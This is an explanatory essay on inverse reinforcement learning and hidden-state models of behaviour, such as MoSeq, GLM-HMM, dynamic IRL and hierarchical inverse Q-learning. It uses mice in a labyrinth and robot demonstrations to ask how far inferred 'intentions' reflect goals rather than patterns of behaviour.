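# Inferring latent intentions from demonstrations: what learned models show about goals and what they show only about behaviour

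## Trajectories, policies, rewards and intentions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function (numbers for how much the agent gains from each state or action), and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Biologists apply the method to animals, and engineers use it to predict how drivers will behave or to train robots from human demonstrations. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed it as a way to give machines human goals that nobody has managed to write down.

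The simplest IRL methods assume that a demonstrator has one reward function throughout. Animals and people change goals, so some newer methods divide the record into stretches and assign each one a latent intention, a hidden variable that the analyst interprets as the goal active at that time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), for example, fits such a model to data from mice in a maze and labels two of the intentions "thirsty" and "tired". These labels describe what a mouse wants or feels, but the data consist of its positions and turns. How well the data support the labels depends on what the model contains.

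### A mouse, a water port and a home cage

The mice in the running example come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Each mouse spent seven hours alone, free to move between a home cage and a dark labyrinth. The labyrinth's corridors fork repeatedly and lead to 64 dead ends, one of which has a water port. When a mouse pokes the port with its nose, the port releases a drop and then gives nothing for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only there. Through the night they ran to the port, wandered, went back to the cage and returned to the labyrinth.

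A *state* is the description of the situation that the next decision depends on. Rosenberg and colleagues reduced their video to the sequence of nodes that the mouse entered, out of 127 (63 junctions and 64 dead ends), so the natural state is the node where the mouse stands. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state. At a junction the mouse can take any of three arms, and at a dead end it can only turn back. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and a model assigns a probability to each possible next state. These probabilities are trivial in a maze, because a mouse that takes the left arm arrives at the left node, but not for a car on ice, which may not go where it is steered. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one demonstration, such as one visit to the maze.

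Together with rewards, these parts make a Markov decision process, the standard framework of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on how the analyst defines the state as well as on the world. For example, just after a drink the port is empty and the mouse is a little less thirsty, but the node number doesn't show either fact. The analyst can add these facts to the state, or leave them out and let a hidden variable compensate. A latent intention may therefore represent a desire, but it may also represent a clock or a memory that the analyst left out of the state.

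A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might give the probabilities at a junction as 80 per cent for going left, 15 per cent for going right and 5 per cent for going back. This describes an animal's behaviour but not its purpose. A *reward function* represents purpose, at least formally. For a thirsty mouse, the simplest reward function is 1 for a successful poke at the port and 0 for everything else.

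At most junctions the immediate reward is then zero whichever way the mouse turns, and the model needs some way to credit a turn with the drop that lies six corridors further on. It does this with *long-run value*, the expected sum of all later rewards, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

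Here s is the present state, a is the action taken now, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of this step and the following ones. In the labyrinth, the shortest route from the entrance to the port takes six steps, and each wrong turn adds two. Suppose γ is 0.9 and only the next drop counts. A mouse six steps away that takes the correct arm and makes no mistake afterwards drinks on its sixth step, so that arm has a value of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Either wrong arm delays the drink to the eighth step and has a value of 0.9⁷, about 0.48.

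### The Boltzmann policy

A perfect maximiser would take the correct arm every time. Real mice do not: even late in the night, about a quarter of the runs from the entrance to the port contained a detour. A model that gives wrong turns a probability of zero fails at the first one. Many IRL methods therefore assume a Boltzmann policy, also called softmax, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with a closely related branch of econometrics, give it as

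π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every action b available in state s, and σ is a noise scale. At the junction above, with σ at 0.1, the correct arm gets a probability of about 61 per cent and each wrong arm about 20. With σ at 0.05 the correct arm rises to 82.5 per cent. With σ at 1 it falls to 36, barely better than picking at random among three, and as σ approaches zero the mouse becomes the perfect maximiser again.

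This formula assumes that the mouse makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose it more reward. Any such link from a reward function to a policy is called a planner, and the Boltzmann policy is the most common one. An analyst can use the Boltzmann policy without assuming that the wrong turns are mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula for agents who always choose what is best for them but act partly on considerations that the observer cannot see.

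### Hidden states and how to fit them

If the state is only the node, a single policy cannot describe a mouse that heads for the port from a given junction early in the night and reliably heads home from the same junction later; it can only average the two behaviours. The usual remedy is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that at every step the animal is in one of a few states that the observer never sees. Its *emission model* gives the probability of each behaviour in each hidden state. Its *switching model* gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another between steps, which in the basic version depends only on the current hidden state.

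In an example with two hidden states, A and B, the mouse turns towards the port 90 per cent of the time under A and 20 per cent under B, and each state has a 95 per cent chance of persisting from one step to the next. An analyst who knew which steps belonged to A could estimate the turning rate under A by counting, and one who knew the turning rates could fairly easily tell which steps belonged to A, but at the start the analyst knows neither.

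Expectation-maximisation gets round this by starting from a guess. Suppose the guess is the figures just given, and A and B seem equally likely before a particular turn. If the mouse then turns towards the port, the probability that A was active becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. The neighbouring steps adjust this probability. For example, a long run of turns towards the port raises it, because switches are rare. After doing this for every step, the algorithm re-estimates the habits of A and B and the switching rates, counting this turn as 82 per cent A's and 18 per cent B's (or whatever the adjusted figures are). It then uses the new estimates to recalculate the probabilities of the hidden states, and repeats the cycle until the estimates barely change. No round makes the recorded behaviour less probable under the model. The algorithm can still stop at a mediocre answer that small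 changes do not improve, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

Models that infer intentions produce numbered states with probabilities attached, and people name the states. In the 2023 mouse model, intention 1 was a policy of moving from the port towards the entrance and staying there, and was named "tired"; intention 2 led straight to the port and was named "thirsty". "Thirsty" dominated at the beginning and gradually gave way to "tired", which fits a mouse that drinks its fill and goes home. For the animals that had free access to water at home, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* settled on two intentions with the help of a statistical criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and called them "exploring" and "tired". Rosenberg and colleagues had divided the thirsty animals' behaviour into drinking, leaving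 and exploring, and found that exploring took up 84 per cent of their time in the maze. "Thirsty" and "tired" leave no obvious place for exploring. I read this as a warning that the number of intentions and their names depend on somebody's judgement, not as a refutation of either scheme.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring a reward

A hidden state's emission model can be a policy alone or a reward function combined with a planner. This choice mirrors an older division between methods of learning from demonstrations. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs. IRL infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then derives a policy from it.

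Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, advise choosing between a policy and a reward function by which describes the behaviour more compactly. For runs to the water port, the reward function is much more compact. A cloned policy requires two free probabilities at each of 63 junctions, or 126 numbers, whereas a reward of 1 at the port, a discount factor and a noise scale are enough to generate all of them, given a map of the maze. For exploration, a policy may be more compact. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a walker with only four turning biases, such as a preference for alternating left and right, and it searched the maze with about 87 per cent of the real animals' efficiency. The walker had no reward function and no memory of where it had been beyond its last move.

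The case for inferring a reward goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gives a scientific reason and a practical one. The scientific reason is that if animals and people behave like reinforcement learners, a researcher who wants to model them needs to know what reward they are pursuing but cannot observe it directly. The practical reason is that an engineer who wants a machine to do a task well may find it easier to collect demonstrations than to write a good reward function by hand. For example, according to Rawat and Rust, the developers of Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

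The practical aim also explains why a copied policy may not be enough. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. If someone blocks a corridor, a planner with the reward function and a new map will find the detour, but a cloned policy will keep choosing the blocked corridor.

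The two reasons set different standards of success. An engineer can accept any reward function that produces good routes. But many different reward functions can reproduce the same path, so a biologist who reports that a mouse is seeking water can be wrong even if the inferred reward reproduces the mouse's path perfectly. Alignment work has to meet both standards, because a system that acts on inferred human goals will meet situations that nobody has demonstrated.

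### Four claims behind "the model found an intention"

The statement that a model has found an intention can mean any of four things, and the stronger claims need additional evidence.

The weakest claim is that a pattern of movement recurs. The drinking, leaving and exploring modes are such patterns, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined by the shape of the path: a direct run to the port, a direct run to the exit, and everything else. An analyst can sort a night's recording into these modes without any view about why the mouse moves that way.

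Claiming a *policy* means also claiming that the same action probabilities hold whenever the hidden state is active, including in data not used for fitting. The usual score is held-out log-likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes that unseen data. In the labyrinth study, the researchers fitted models of exploration to 80 per cent of each animal's trajectory and tested them on the rest. If a mouse were equally likely to take any of three arms, the uncertainty about its next turn would be 1.585 bits. The best models used the last few nodes the mouse had visited, with no reward function, and reduced this uncertainty to about 1.24 bits.

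A *reward* claim is that some reward function, passed through the assumed planner, yields the policy. Such a reward rationalises the behaviour, meaning that the turns would make sense for an agent that had it. A reward at the port rationalises the "thirsty" policy, but this does not show that the mouse has that reward.

The strongest claim is that the hidden state corresponds to a *goal* that would still guide the agent if circumstances changed. A mouse with a goal changes its turns when the old ones stop leading to water, and stops running to the port when it no longer wants water, whereas a mouse with a fixed policy keeps making the same turns in both cases.

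Psychologists have long had tests for the difference, reviewed in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026). In outcome devaluation, an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less appealing, by pairing it with illness or letting the animal eat its fill, and tests whether the animal still presses when no food arrives. After moderate training, animals press less, so a prediction of that particular food was driving them. After very long training, they may keep pressing as before, which researchers take as a sign of habit. A reward function for food could fit the behaviour of both groups before the test.

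The other classic test is to change the route. Pereira and colleagues built mazes from a grid of towers and removable walkways, lit up a randomly chosen tower as the goal on each trial, and looked at the points where taking the shortest path meant moving away from the goal in straight-line distance. On new layouts designed to distinguish following the shortest path from heading straight for the goal, the mice chose the shortest path well above chance from the first day. A fixed sequence of turns could not have produced this result, so mice are capable of navigation that deserves to be called goal-directed.

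The evidence from the labyrinth does not establish that the "thirsty" state deserves its name. Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four experienced mice. Three went to the correct port on their first entry, and the fourth visited the wrong end once first. This counts against the idea that they were following a scent trail on the floor, but the route from the entrance kept the same shape, so mice repeating a memorised series of turns would also have reached the correct port. The comparison with mice that had water at home helps little, because the port gave those mice nothing and they had no chance to learn the run. Many of the fast, flawless runs late in the night ended at a port that was still in its 90-second pause, as would happen if the mice wanted water but could not tell when the pause ended, or if they were running out of habit.

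## Models whose hidden states produce movements or actions directly

A model can divide behaviour into hidden states without using reward, by giving each state a rule for what the animal does next. Neuroscientists use such models to describe movement and choice, and robotics researchers use closely related ones to divide demonstrations into reusable skills. Researchers often give the states names such as "freezing" or "engaged", which sound like intentions, although the model contains only the rules.

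### A separate rule of motion for each state

In the basic hidden Markov model, the behaviour at each step depends only on the hidden state. That works for a turn at a junction but not for a moving body, whose posture a fraction of a second from now depends mostly on its posture now. The autoregressive hidden Markov model (AR-HMM) adds this dependence. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts a quantity from its own recent values, and each hidden state has its own formula for doing so. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, give a simple version:

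sₜ₊₁ = A_z sₜ + vₜ

Here sₜ is a list of numbers describing the position or posture at time t, A_z is the matrix for hidden state z, and vₜ is random noise. A slightly more general version adds a constant for each state.

A hidden state in an AR-HMM stands for a way of moving. Suppose the only measurement is the height of a mouse's head in centimetres. Under a "rise" state, the next height is 0.8 times the present one plus 1.6. Under a "stay low" state, it is 0.8 times the present one plus 0.6. A mouse that starts at 3 cm climbs to 4.0, 4.8 and 5.4 cm under the first rule and stays at 3 cm under the second. If the camera shows 4.8 cm in one frame and 5.4 cm in the next, "rise" predicts 5.44 cm for the second frame and "stay low" predicts 4.44 cm. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, the observed step is about 165 times more probable under "rise". The height of 4.8 cm alone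 would not identify the state, because a mouse on its way down also passes through that height.

The "rise" rule pulls the mouse's head towards 8 cm, where the movement would settle if it continued. The rule alone doesn't show that 8 cm is the mouse's goal, since a cooling cup of tea follows an equation of the same form, with room temperature in place of 8 cm. We can't tell from the rule whether the mouse would find another way up if something blocked this one.

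In a maze, the position is a node, and each hidden state's rule becomes a table of probabilities for the next node. If every turn leads to exactly one node, this table is equivalent to a policy, and the AR-HMM is behaviour cloning with several policies and a switch between them. SWIRL, the reward-based model of Ke and colleagues, reduces to this special case without its memory of past states.

### MoSeq and the syllables of mouse movement

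In *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015) applied an AR-HMM to mice exploring an empty arena, a method that became known as MoSeq (Motion Sequencing). A depth camera above the arena measured the height of the visible parts of the mouse's body. Software cut the mouse out of each frame, rotated it so that its spine always pointed the same way, and compressed the image to ten numbers. These numbers changed slowly for a few hundred milliseconds, jumped, and then changed slowly again. The researchers set the model to look for states on that timescale.

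They then compared several models. In the simplest, each state was a fixed pose and any state could follow any other. In others, a state could be a smooth movement, or some states could follow each other more often than others, or both. The AR-HMM, which has both features, predicted held-out recordings best.

From 500 minutes of video of 25 mice in a round arena, the model extracted about 60 recurring movements, 51 of which covered 95 per cent of the frames. Wiltschko and colleagues proposed calling these movements "syllables". They watched clips of each syllable after the model had extracted it and described it as, for example, a walk, a pause or a low rear (the mouse rising on its hind legs). Refitting the model from random starting points gave very similar syllables. When the researchers fed it artificial data with the same correlations as the real data but no repeated units, it found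 no clearly separate syllables.

There is good reason, then, to think that a syllable is a movement mice really repeat, and some evidence that it matters to the brain. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region important for selecting actions, encodes MoSeq syllables, and that experimenters can make a mouse use a particular syllable more by stimulating dopamine release whenever it occurs. These findings support the idea that the brain builds actions from syllables, but they do not show what any of the actions are for. A syllable cannot even represent a destination, because the cropped and rotated images do not show where in the arena the mouse is.

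Two experiments by Wiltschko and colleagues show that syllables can be a poor guide to a mouse's purpose. In one, they released a chemical from fox odour into one quarter of a square box. The mice sniffed at that quarter, then avoided it and froze for long periods. The model could describe all of this without new syllables, mainly as a change in the order of existing ones. The most common run of three freezing syllables occurred 716 times in 300 minutes with the odour, against 17 times in 480 minutes without it. The mice also used one rearing syllable, a single hidden state in the model, both for ordinary exploration and to check for a predator. It was no more frequent overall with the odour than before, but it now clustered in the quarter where the odour was released.

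The other experiment compared the round arena with the square box. Mice followed the walls in both, presumably for much the same reason. In the round arena they bent their bodies to match the curve, and the model assigned this movement a different syllable from following straight walls. If the reason was the same, the model split behaviour with one purpose between two hidden states because the body moved differently.

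The number of syllables also depends on the analyst's choices. Weinreb and colleagues adapted MoSeq to ordinary video, in which software tracks points on the body. The user sets a "stickiness" parameter that controls how readily the model switches state. When they applied it to walking flies with a short target timescale, the model divided fast walking into six states, one for each phase of the stride. With longer timescales, the six merged into two and then into one. In mice, turning was a single state when tracked in two dimensions, but three states, with the nose at different heights, when tracked in three. Wiltschko and colleagues report that their method finds more syllables when it has more data. The number of hidden states is therefore a poor guide to how many things an animal is trying to do.

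It is equally hard to infer a change in what an animal wants from a change in how often a syllable occurs. In *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury*, for example, four syllables correspond to accelerating forwards, and three of them became rarer one day after the injury. The obvious explanation is that the mice could no longer move as they had before, regardless of what they wanted.

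If this kind of model represents a goal, it probably does so at a level above the syllables. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* describes the probability of the next syllable as depending on the current one and on a further latent state, such as hunger. This fits the fox experiment, in which the threat changed the order and location of movements far more than the movements themselves. But hunger is then an extra hypothesis, and the analyst needs evidence for it other than the list of syllables.

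### Strategies in a choice task

Other models have hidden states that produce choices instead of movements, and the names given to those states sound more mental. In experiments on perception, rodents often choose wrongly even when the right answer is easy to see. These errors, called lapses, can occur on 10 to 20 per cent of trials. The standard model treats them as independent, as if the animal flipped a biased coin on every trial to decide whether to pay attention. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) asked whether lapses come in runs instead, in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, the best-known study to use hidden states this way.

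The data came from 37 trained mice, each with at least 3,000 trials. On every trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, with a contrast between 0 and 100 per cent, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. A correct answer earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and an extra second's wait. The researchers analysed only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side.

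Their model, a GLM-HMM, is a hidden Markov model in which each state has its own regression (GLM stands for generalised linear model). In state k, the probability of choosing right is

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w_k · x)),

where x contains four inputs: the contrast, counted as positive on the right and negative on the left; a constant; the mouse's previous choice; and the side of the previous pattern. The weights w_k determine how much each input counts in that state. Suppose one state has a weight of 6 on contrast and zero on everything else. A pattern on the right at 25 per cent contrast then produces a right choice 82 per cent of the time. In a state with a weight of 1 on contrast and −1 on the constant, the same pattern produces a right choice only 32 per cent of the time.

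Ashwood and colleagues settled on three states. In the state they named "engaged", choices depended heavily on the pattern. In "biased-left" and "biased-right", choices depended less on the pattern and favoured one side. One mouse chose correctly on 80 per cent of trials overall, but on 90 per cent in the engaged state and about 60 per cent in the other two. The typical mouse spent 69 per cent of its trials engaged. Engaged spells lasted a median of 24 trials and biased spells 12 or 13, whereas in a coin-flip model with a lapse rate of 20 per cent, spells of lapsing average 1.25 trials.

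The three-state model predicted held-out choices better for all 37 mice. A single regression got 78 per cent of choices right on average. The three-state model's accuracy was on average 4.2 per cent higher than the regression's and 2.8 per cent higher than the standard lapse model's. These differences are small on any one trial but add up over many. For the example mouse, the gain over the lapse model was 0.09 bits per trial, which makes the 900 test trials about 10²⁴ times more probable under the three-state model.

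Two further checks make the states more believable. Ashwood and colleagues fitted a rival model in which the weights drift gradually instead of jumping, and it did worse for every mouse. Response times, which they had not used in the fitting, also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 animals. In rats, *Diurnal rhythms of choice* compared the GLM-HMM with a state model built on a different account of how decisions form, and both gave similar states. The number of states is less certain. Models with four or five states predicted slightly better, but Ashwood and colleagues kept three because they were simpler to interpret. In a second task, where mice judged how fast a light was flashing, they chose four, adding a "win-stay" state in which the mouse tended to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. When they studied 27 people judging moving dots, a model with two or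 three states did better than the lapse model for 24 of them, but in the two-state model, which suited most people, the states differed mainly in which answer the person favoured.

"Engaged" thus refers to a large weight on the pattern, which does not show how much the mouse wants water. The task gave water for correct answers throughout, and a mouse that is right 60 per cent of the time still drinks quite often. A biased mouse may want water just as much as an engaged one and be attending less, or be testing whether one side gives more water. Ashwood and colleagues leave this open, and suggest exploration, incomplete learning of the task and the brain's limited capacity as possible reasons for the states. In the flashing-light task they looked for signs of tiredness or satisfied thirst at the end of sessions and found no consistent pattern, though the sessions may have been too short to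 show one. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links similar performance states in mice to arousal, which can change while the goal stays the same.

### Skills and plans in robot demonstrations

Machine learning researchers also look in demonstrations for pieces of behaviour that a robot or simulated agent can reuse. They call these pieces skills or, in one influential framework, options. An option is a policy plus a rule for when to stop following it.

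In *CompILE*, Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a model to cut demonstrations into segments and give each segment a code that selects a policy. The model learns by behaviour cloning, so a code is judged by whether it reproduces the demonstrated actions. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that CompILE samples a skill's duration when the skill begins, whereas an option may end at any step. In one test, a simulated arm touched three coloured targets in a set order. Given the number of segments, CompILE placed the boundaries exactly right 62 per cent of the time. When Kipf and colleagues also supplied the identity of each target during training, the figure rose to 99.5 per cent.

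In a grid world, the true instructions referred to types of object, such as "visit a tree", but CompILE learned codes that mostly referred to locations. A code for "go to the upper left" reproduces a demonstration if the tree is there, but it would send the agent to the wrong place if the tree moved, so it doesn't capture the demonstrator's goal. The codes were still useful as skills, because an agent that could call on them learned tasks that agents without them failed to learn.

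*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) represents the goal and the hidden variable separately. People used a simulated robot arm to do whatever they liked at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons. The method takes random windows of about a second from the recordings and treats the last frame of each as the goal. One network compresses the whole window into a "latent plan", which is the hidden variable, and a policy learns to reproduce the actions from the current state, the goal and the plan. A second network learns to propose plans from the first and last frames alone, so the robot can later pursue a goal that a user supplies as an image.

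The model includes a latent plan because a person can reach the same goal in many ways. Lynch and colleagues give the example of getting a ball into a cup by placing, tossing or bouncing it. Given the exact positions of the objects, a single policy trained on play succeeded on 85.5 per cent of attempts at 18 tasks, against 70.3 per cent for 18 separate policies cloned from demonstrations of each task. The learned plans also clustered by activity, with drawer movements in one region and button movements in another. But a latent plan describes how the person moved, and the "goal" used in training does not state their intent either. If a window ends while the hand is still reaching for the drawer, its goal is a hand in mid-air. *PLATO* (2022) later replaced the random windows with whole interactions with an object, which at least divides the play at more sensible points.

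### Two routes to water and a shared corridor

A hypothetical ring-shaped maze has a home cage at one end and a water port at the other, joined by a west corridor and an east corridor of equal length. A mouse leaves the cage only to drink. It uses both corridors equally often overall, but on 90 per cent of runs it repeats the route it took last time. A single policy that depends only on position can do no better than give each corridor a probability of 50 per cent, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per run. A model with two persistent hidden states, one for each corridor, gives the corridor used last time a probability of 90 per cent, which cuts the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. Over 100 held-out runs, the data are roughly 10¹⁶ times more probable under the two-state model than under the single policy.

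The analyst should prefer the two-state model but would be wrong to report two goals, because the hidden state serves as a memory of the last route. A single policy would predict just as well if it took that route as an input.

The opposite error can happen in the labyrinth of Rosenberg and colleagues, where the first three turns on the way to the water port also lead to seven other dead ends. A mouse going for a drink and a mouse setting out to search that part of the maze can make the same three turns. Suppose a model has separate states for drinking and searching, under which those turns are equally probable, and it gives drinking a 70 per cent probability at the entrance. If nothing before or after the turns distinguishes the two, the probability is still 70 per cent three turns later. A fitted model might not separate them at all, because a single "run in" state predicts the shared turns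 equally well with fewer parameters. Calling that state "thirsty" because many of the runs end at the port would mislabel the runs that end elsewhere.

This happened in Kipf and colleagues' grid world. An agent on its way to one object sometimes walked over another, and at that moment its path looked the same as a completed visit to the second object. The true boundaries between tasks therefore became ambiguous, and the model's learned rule for ending a task could respond to objects the agent had only crossed.

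## Models whose hidden states each carry a reward function

In these models, each hidden state has a reward function, which a planner turns into action probabilities. An analyst can then describe a hidden state by where its rewards lie, such as at a water port, as well as by the turns it makes likely. The first models of this kind assigned one reward function to a whole trajectory. Later ones let the reward change during the trajectory, gradually or in jumps.

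### One intention for each trajectory

Someone may drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. Recordings of such trips are rarely labelled, and a single reward function fitted to both would describe neither. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort unlabelled trajectories into groups and infer a separate reward function for each group.

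Each reward function is a weighted sum of features that the analyst picks beforehand, such as speed and collisions. The algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation, starts with random weights for each group, derives a Boltzmann policy from each set of weights, and calculates each trajectory's probability under each policy. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and every action in a ten-step trajectory has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The trajectory is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times more probable under the first, so it belongs to that group with a probability of 98 per cent. The algorithm then re-estimates each group's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group, and repeats the cycle.

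Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on 12 trajectories across a 5 by 5 grid with puddles in the middle. Five came from a simulated demonstrator who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm could use up to five groups, and it ended with two distinct policies and three duplicates. It placed the clear cases correctly. It gave one trajectory from the demonstrator who ignored puddles a 30 per cent probability of coming from the one who avoided them, which is reasonable because a demonstrator who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by chance.

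With only one trajectory, the method can mistake a coincidence for a preference. In another example, the demonstrator takes a shortest path to the goal that happens to miss every puddle, and may have picked it at random from many shortest paths. Maximum likelihood still fits a penalty for puddles, because the penalty makes the shortest paths that cross puddles less likely and the observed path more likely.

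In a second test, one person drove a simulated car along a busy motorway in four styles. In the "safe" style, for instance, the driver avoided both collisions and the roadside, while in the "nasty" style the driver hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The system was then given a new drive in the "student" style, which avoided collisions but not the roadside. It calculated the probability that the drive belonged to each group and acted on the average of the groups' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. By the student's own standard, it did better than both a learner that used only the new drive and one that pooled all the drives as if they had a single purpose.

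Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran the same loop with seven learning methods, including some that produce only a policy, so grouping the drives did not require reward functions. Methods that maximised the likelihood of the data worked best. The drives in a group may share a way of driving rather than a goal.

The method also allows only one intention per trajectory. If a mouse runs to the water port and then goes home within a single visit, the method has to fit one reward function to both trips.

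### Goal maps with weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change during a trajectory. Ashwood had also led the study of "engaged" and "biased" mice. In dynamic IRL, the reward is a mixture of a few *goal maps*, each of which assigns a fixed reward to every location. The reward at location s and time t is

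r_t(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

where u₁ and u₂ are the goal maps and the α's are their weights at that moment. For example, one map might have a reward of 1 at the water port and another a reward of 1 at the home cage. If the weight on water falls from 3 to 1 during a visit while the weight on home rises from 1 to 3, the port is worth more at the start and the cage at the end. Halfway through, both have a reward of 2, so the model describes a mouse that both places attract equally. The model assumes that each weight changes by a small random amount at every step, which discourages sudden jumps.

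This structure keeps the number of unknowns manageable. A separate reward for each of the labyrinth's 127 nodes at each of 20 time steps would require 2,540 numbers. Two goal maps with their weights require 2 × (127 + 20), or 294. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other set fixed each time.

Ashwood and colleagues first simulated 200 trajectories of 50 steps in a 5 by 5 grid, using a home map and a water map. The method closely recovered both maps and their changing weights. Models with two maps predicted new trajectories as well as models with three, and the researchers chose two because they knew it was the true number.

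They then applied the method to the labyrinth data of Rosenberg and colleagues. The weights depend only on the time since the start of a trajectory and are the same for every trajectory, so the method needs trajectories that unfold at a similar pace. They used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories from the ten thirsty mice and 207 from the mice with free access to water. Each thirsty mouse made more than 100 visits during the night, so the 200 trajectories cover less than a fifth of the thirsty mice's visits.

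For the thirsty mice, the method produced one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. About six seconds into the visit, home became more rewarding than the port. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue, but the timing makes satiation unlikely. The selected visits averaged about 20 seconds, and the port dispenses nothing for 90 seconds after each drop, so a mouse could get no more than one drop in a typical visit. A mouse that was still thirsty would also have good reason to leave a port that had just stopped dispensing water. The falling weight on water may therefore reflect the state of the port, which the model leaves out.

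The selection also helps to explain why the method found no exploration map for these mice, although Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice spent most of their time in the maze exploring. Short, similar visits are mostly direct trips to the port and back. For the mice with free access to water, the method found a map the researchers called "explore". It had rewards at many nodes, with a very low value at home and the highest value at a node close to home. A mouse following this map would leave the entrance and move into the maze, but the map doesn't show what the mouse gains by doing so.

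Dynamic IRL predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with a fixed reward. This is good evidence that the mice's behaviour changed during a visit in a way that a fixed reward cannot capture, but weaker evidence about why it changed.

### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, the source of the "thirsty" and "tired" labels, replaced the drifting mixture with abrupt switches. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), assumes that every action comes from a Boltzmann policy for one of K reward functions, each representing an intention, and that the active intention follows a Markov chain, as in the basic hidden Markov model. For example, a "thirsty" animal may have a 5 per cent chance of becoming "tired" at the next step, however long it has been thirsty and wherever it is.

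The analyst sets K, the number of intentions. Some earlier methods inferred this number from the data, but they often created redundant intentions and switched rapidly between them. The HIQL paper describes the manual choice as an advantage because it lets researchers decide how finely to distinguish intentions.

HIQL starts with K guessed reward functions and a switching table that gives each intention roughly a 95 per cent chance of persisting. It then repeats these steps:

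1. Compute the Boltzmann policy for each reward function.
2. Work through each trajectory forwards and backwards to find the probability that each intention was active at each step, given the actions before and after it.
3. Re-estimate the starting probabilities and the switching table from these figures.
4. Draw a set of steps for each intention. A step that belongs to "thirsty" with a probability of 82 per cent has an 82 per cent chance of entering the "thirsty" set.
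5. Infer a new reward function from each set.

The first four steps would be almost the same for a model that had only policies. The fifth brings in the rewards.

### From action frequencies to rewards

To infer a reward function, HIQL counts how often the animal took each action in each state and treats those frequencies as its policy. It then runs the Boltzmann formula backwards. With the noise scale set to 1, the formula implies

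Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

for any two actions a and b. If a mouse takes one arm four times as often as another, the long-run value of the first must be higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

Long-run value includes later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the solver subtracts the later part. It defines

μ(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

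The immediate rewards in a state then have to satisfy one linear equation for each action:

r(s, a) − (average of r over the other actions) = μ(s, a) − (average of μ over the other actions).

These equations determine the differences between the rewards in a state but not their overall level, so one natural choice is to make the rewards in each state average zero. Because the value of the next state depends on the rewards there, the solver goes through all the states repeatedly until the estimates converge.

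Suppose a visit ends with a choice among three arms, which the mouse takes 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time. Nothing follows this choice, so μ for each arm is the logarithm of its frequency: −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. Subtracting their average gives rewards of 1.48, −0.19 and −1.29. Putting these rewards into the Boltzmann formula gives back the original 80, 15 and 5 per cent.

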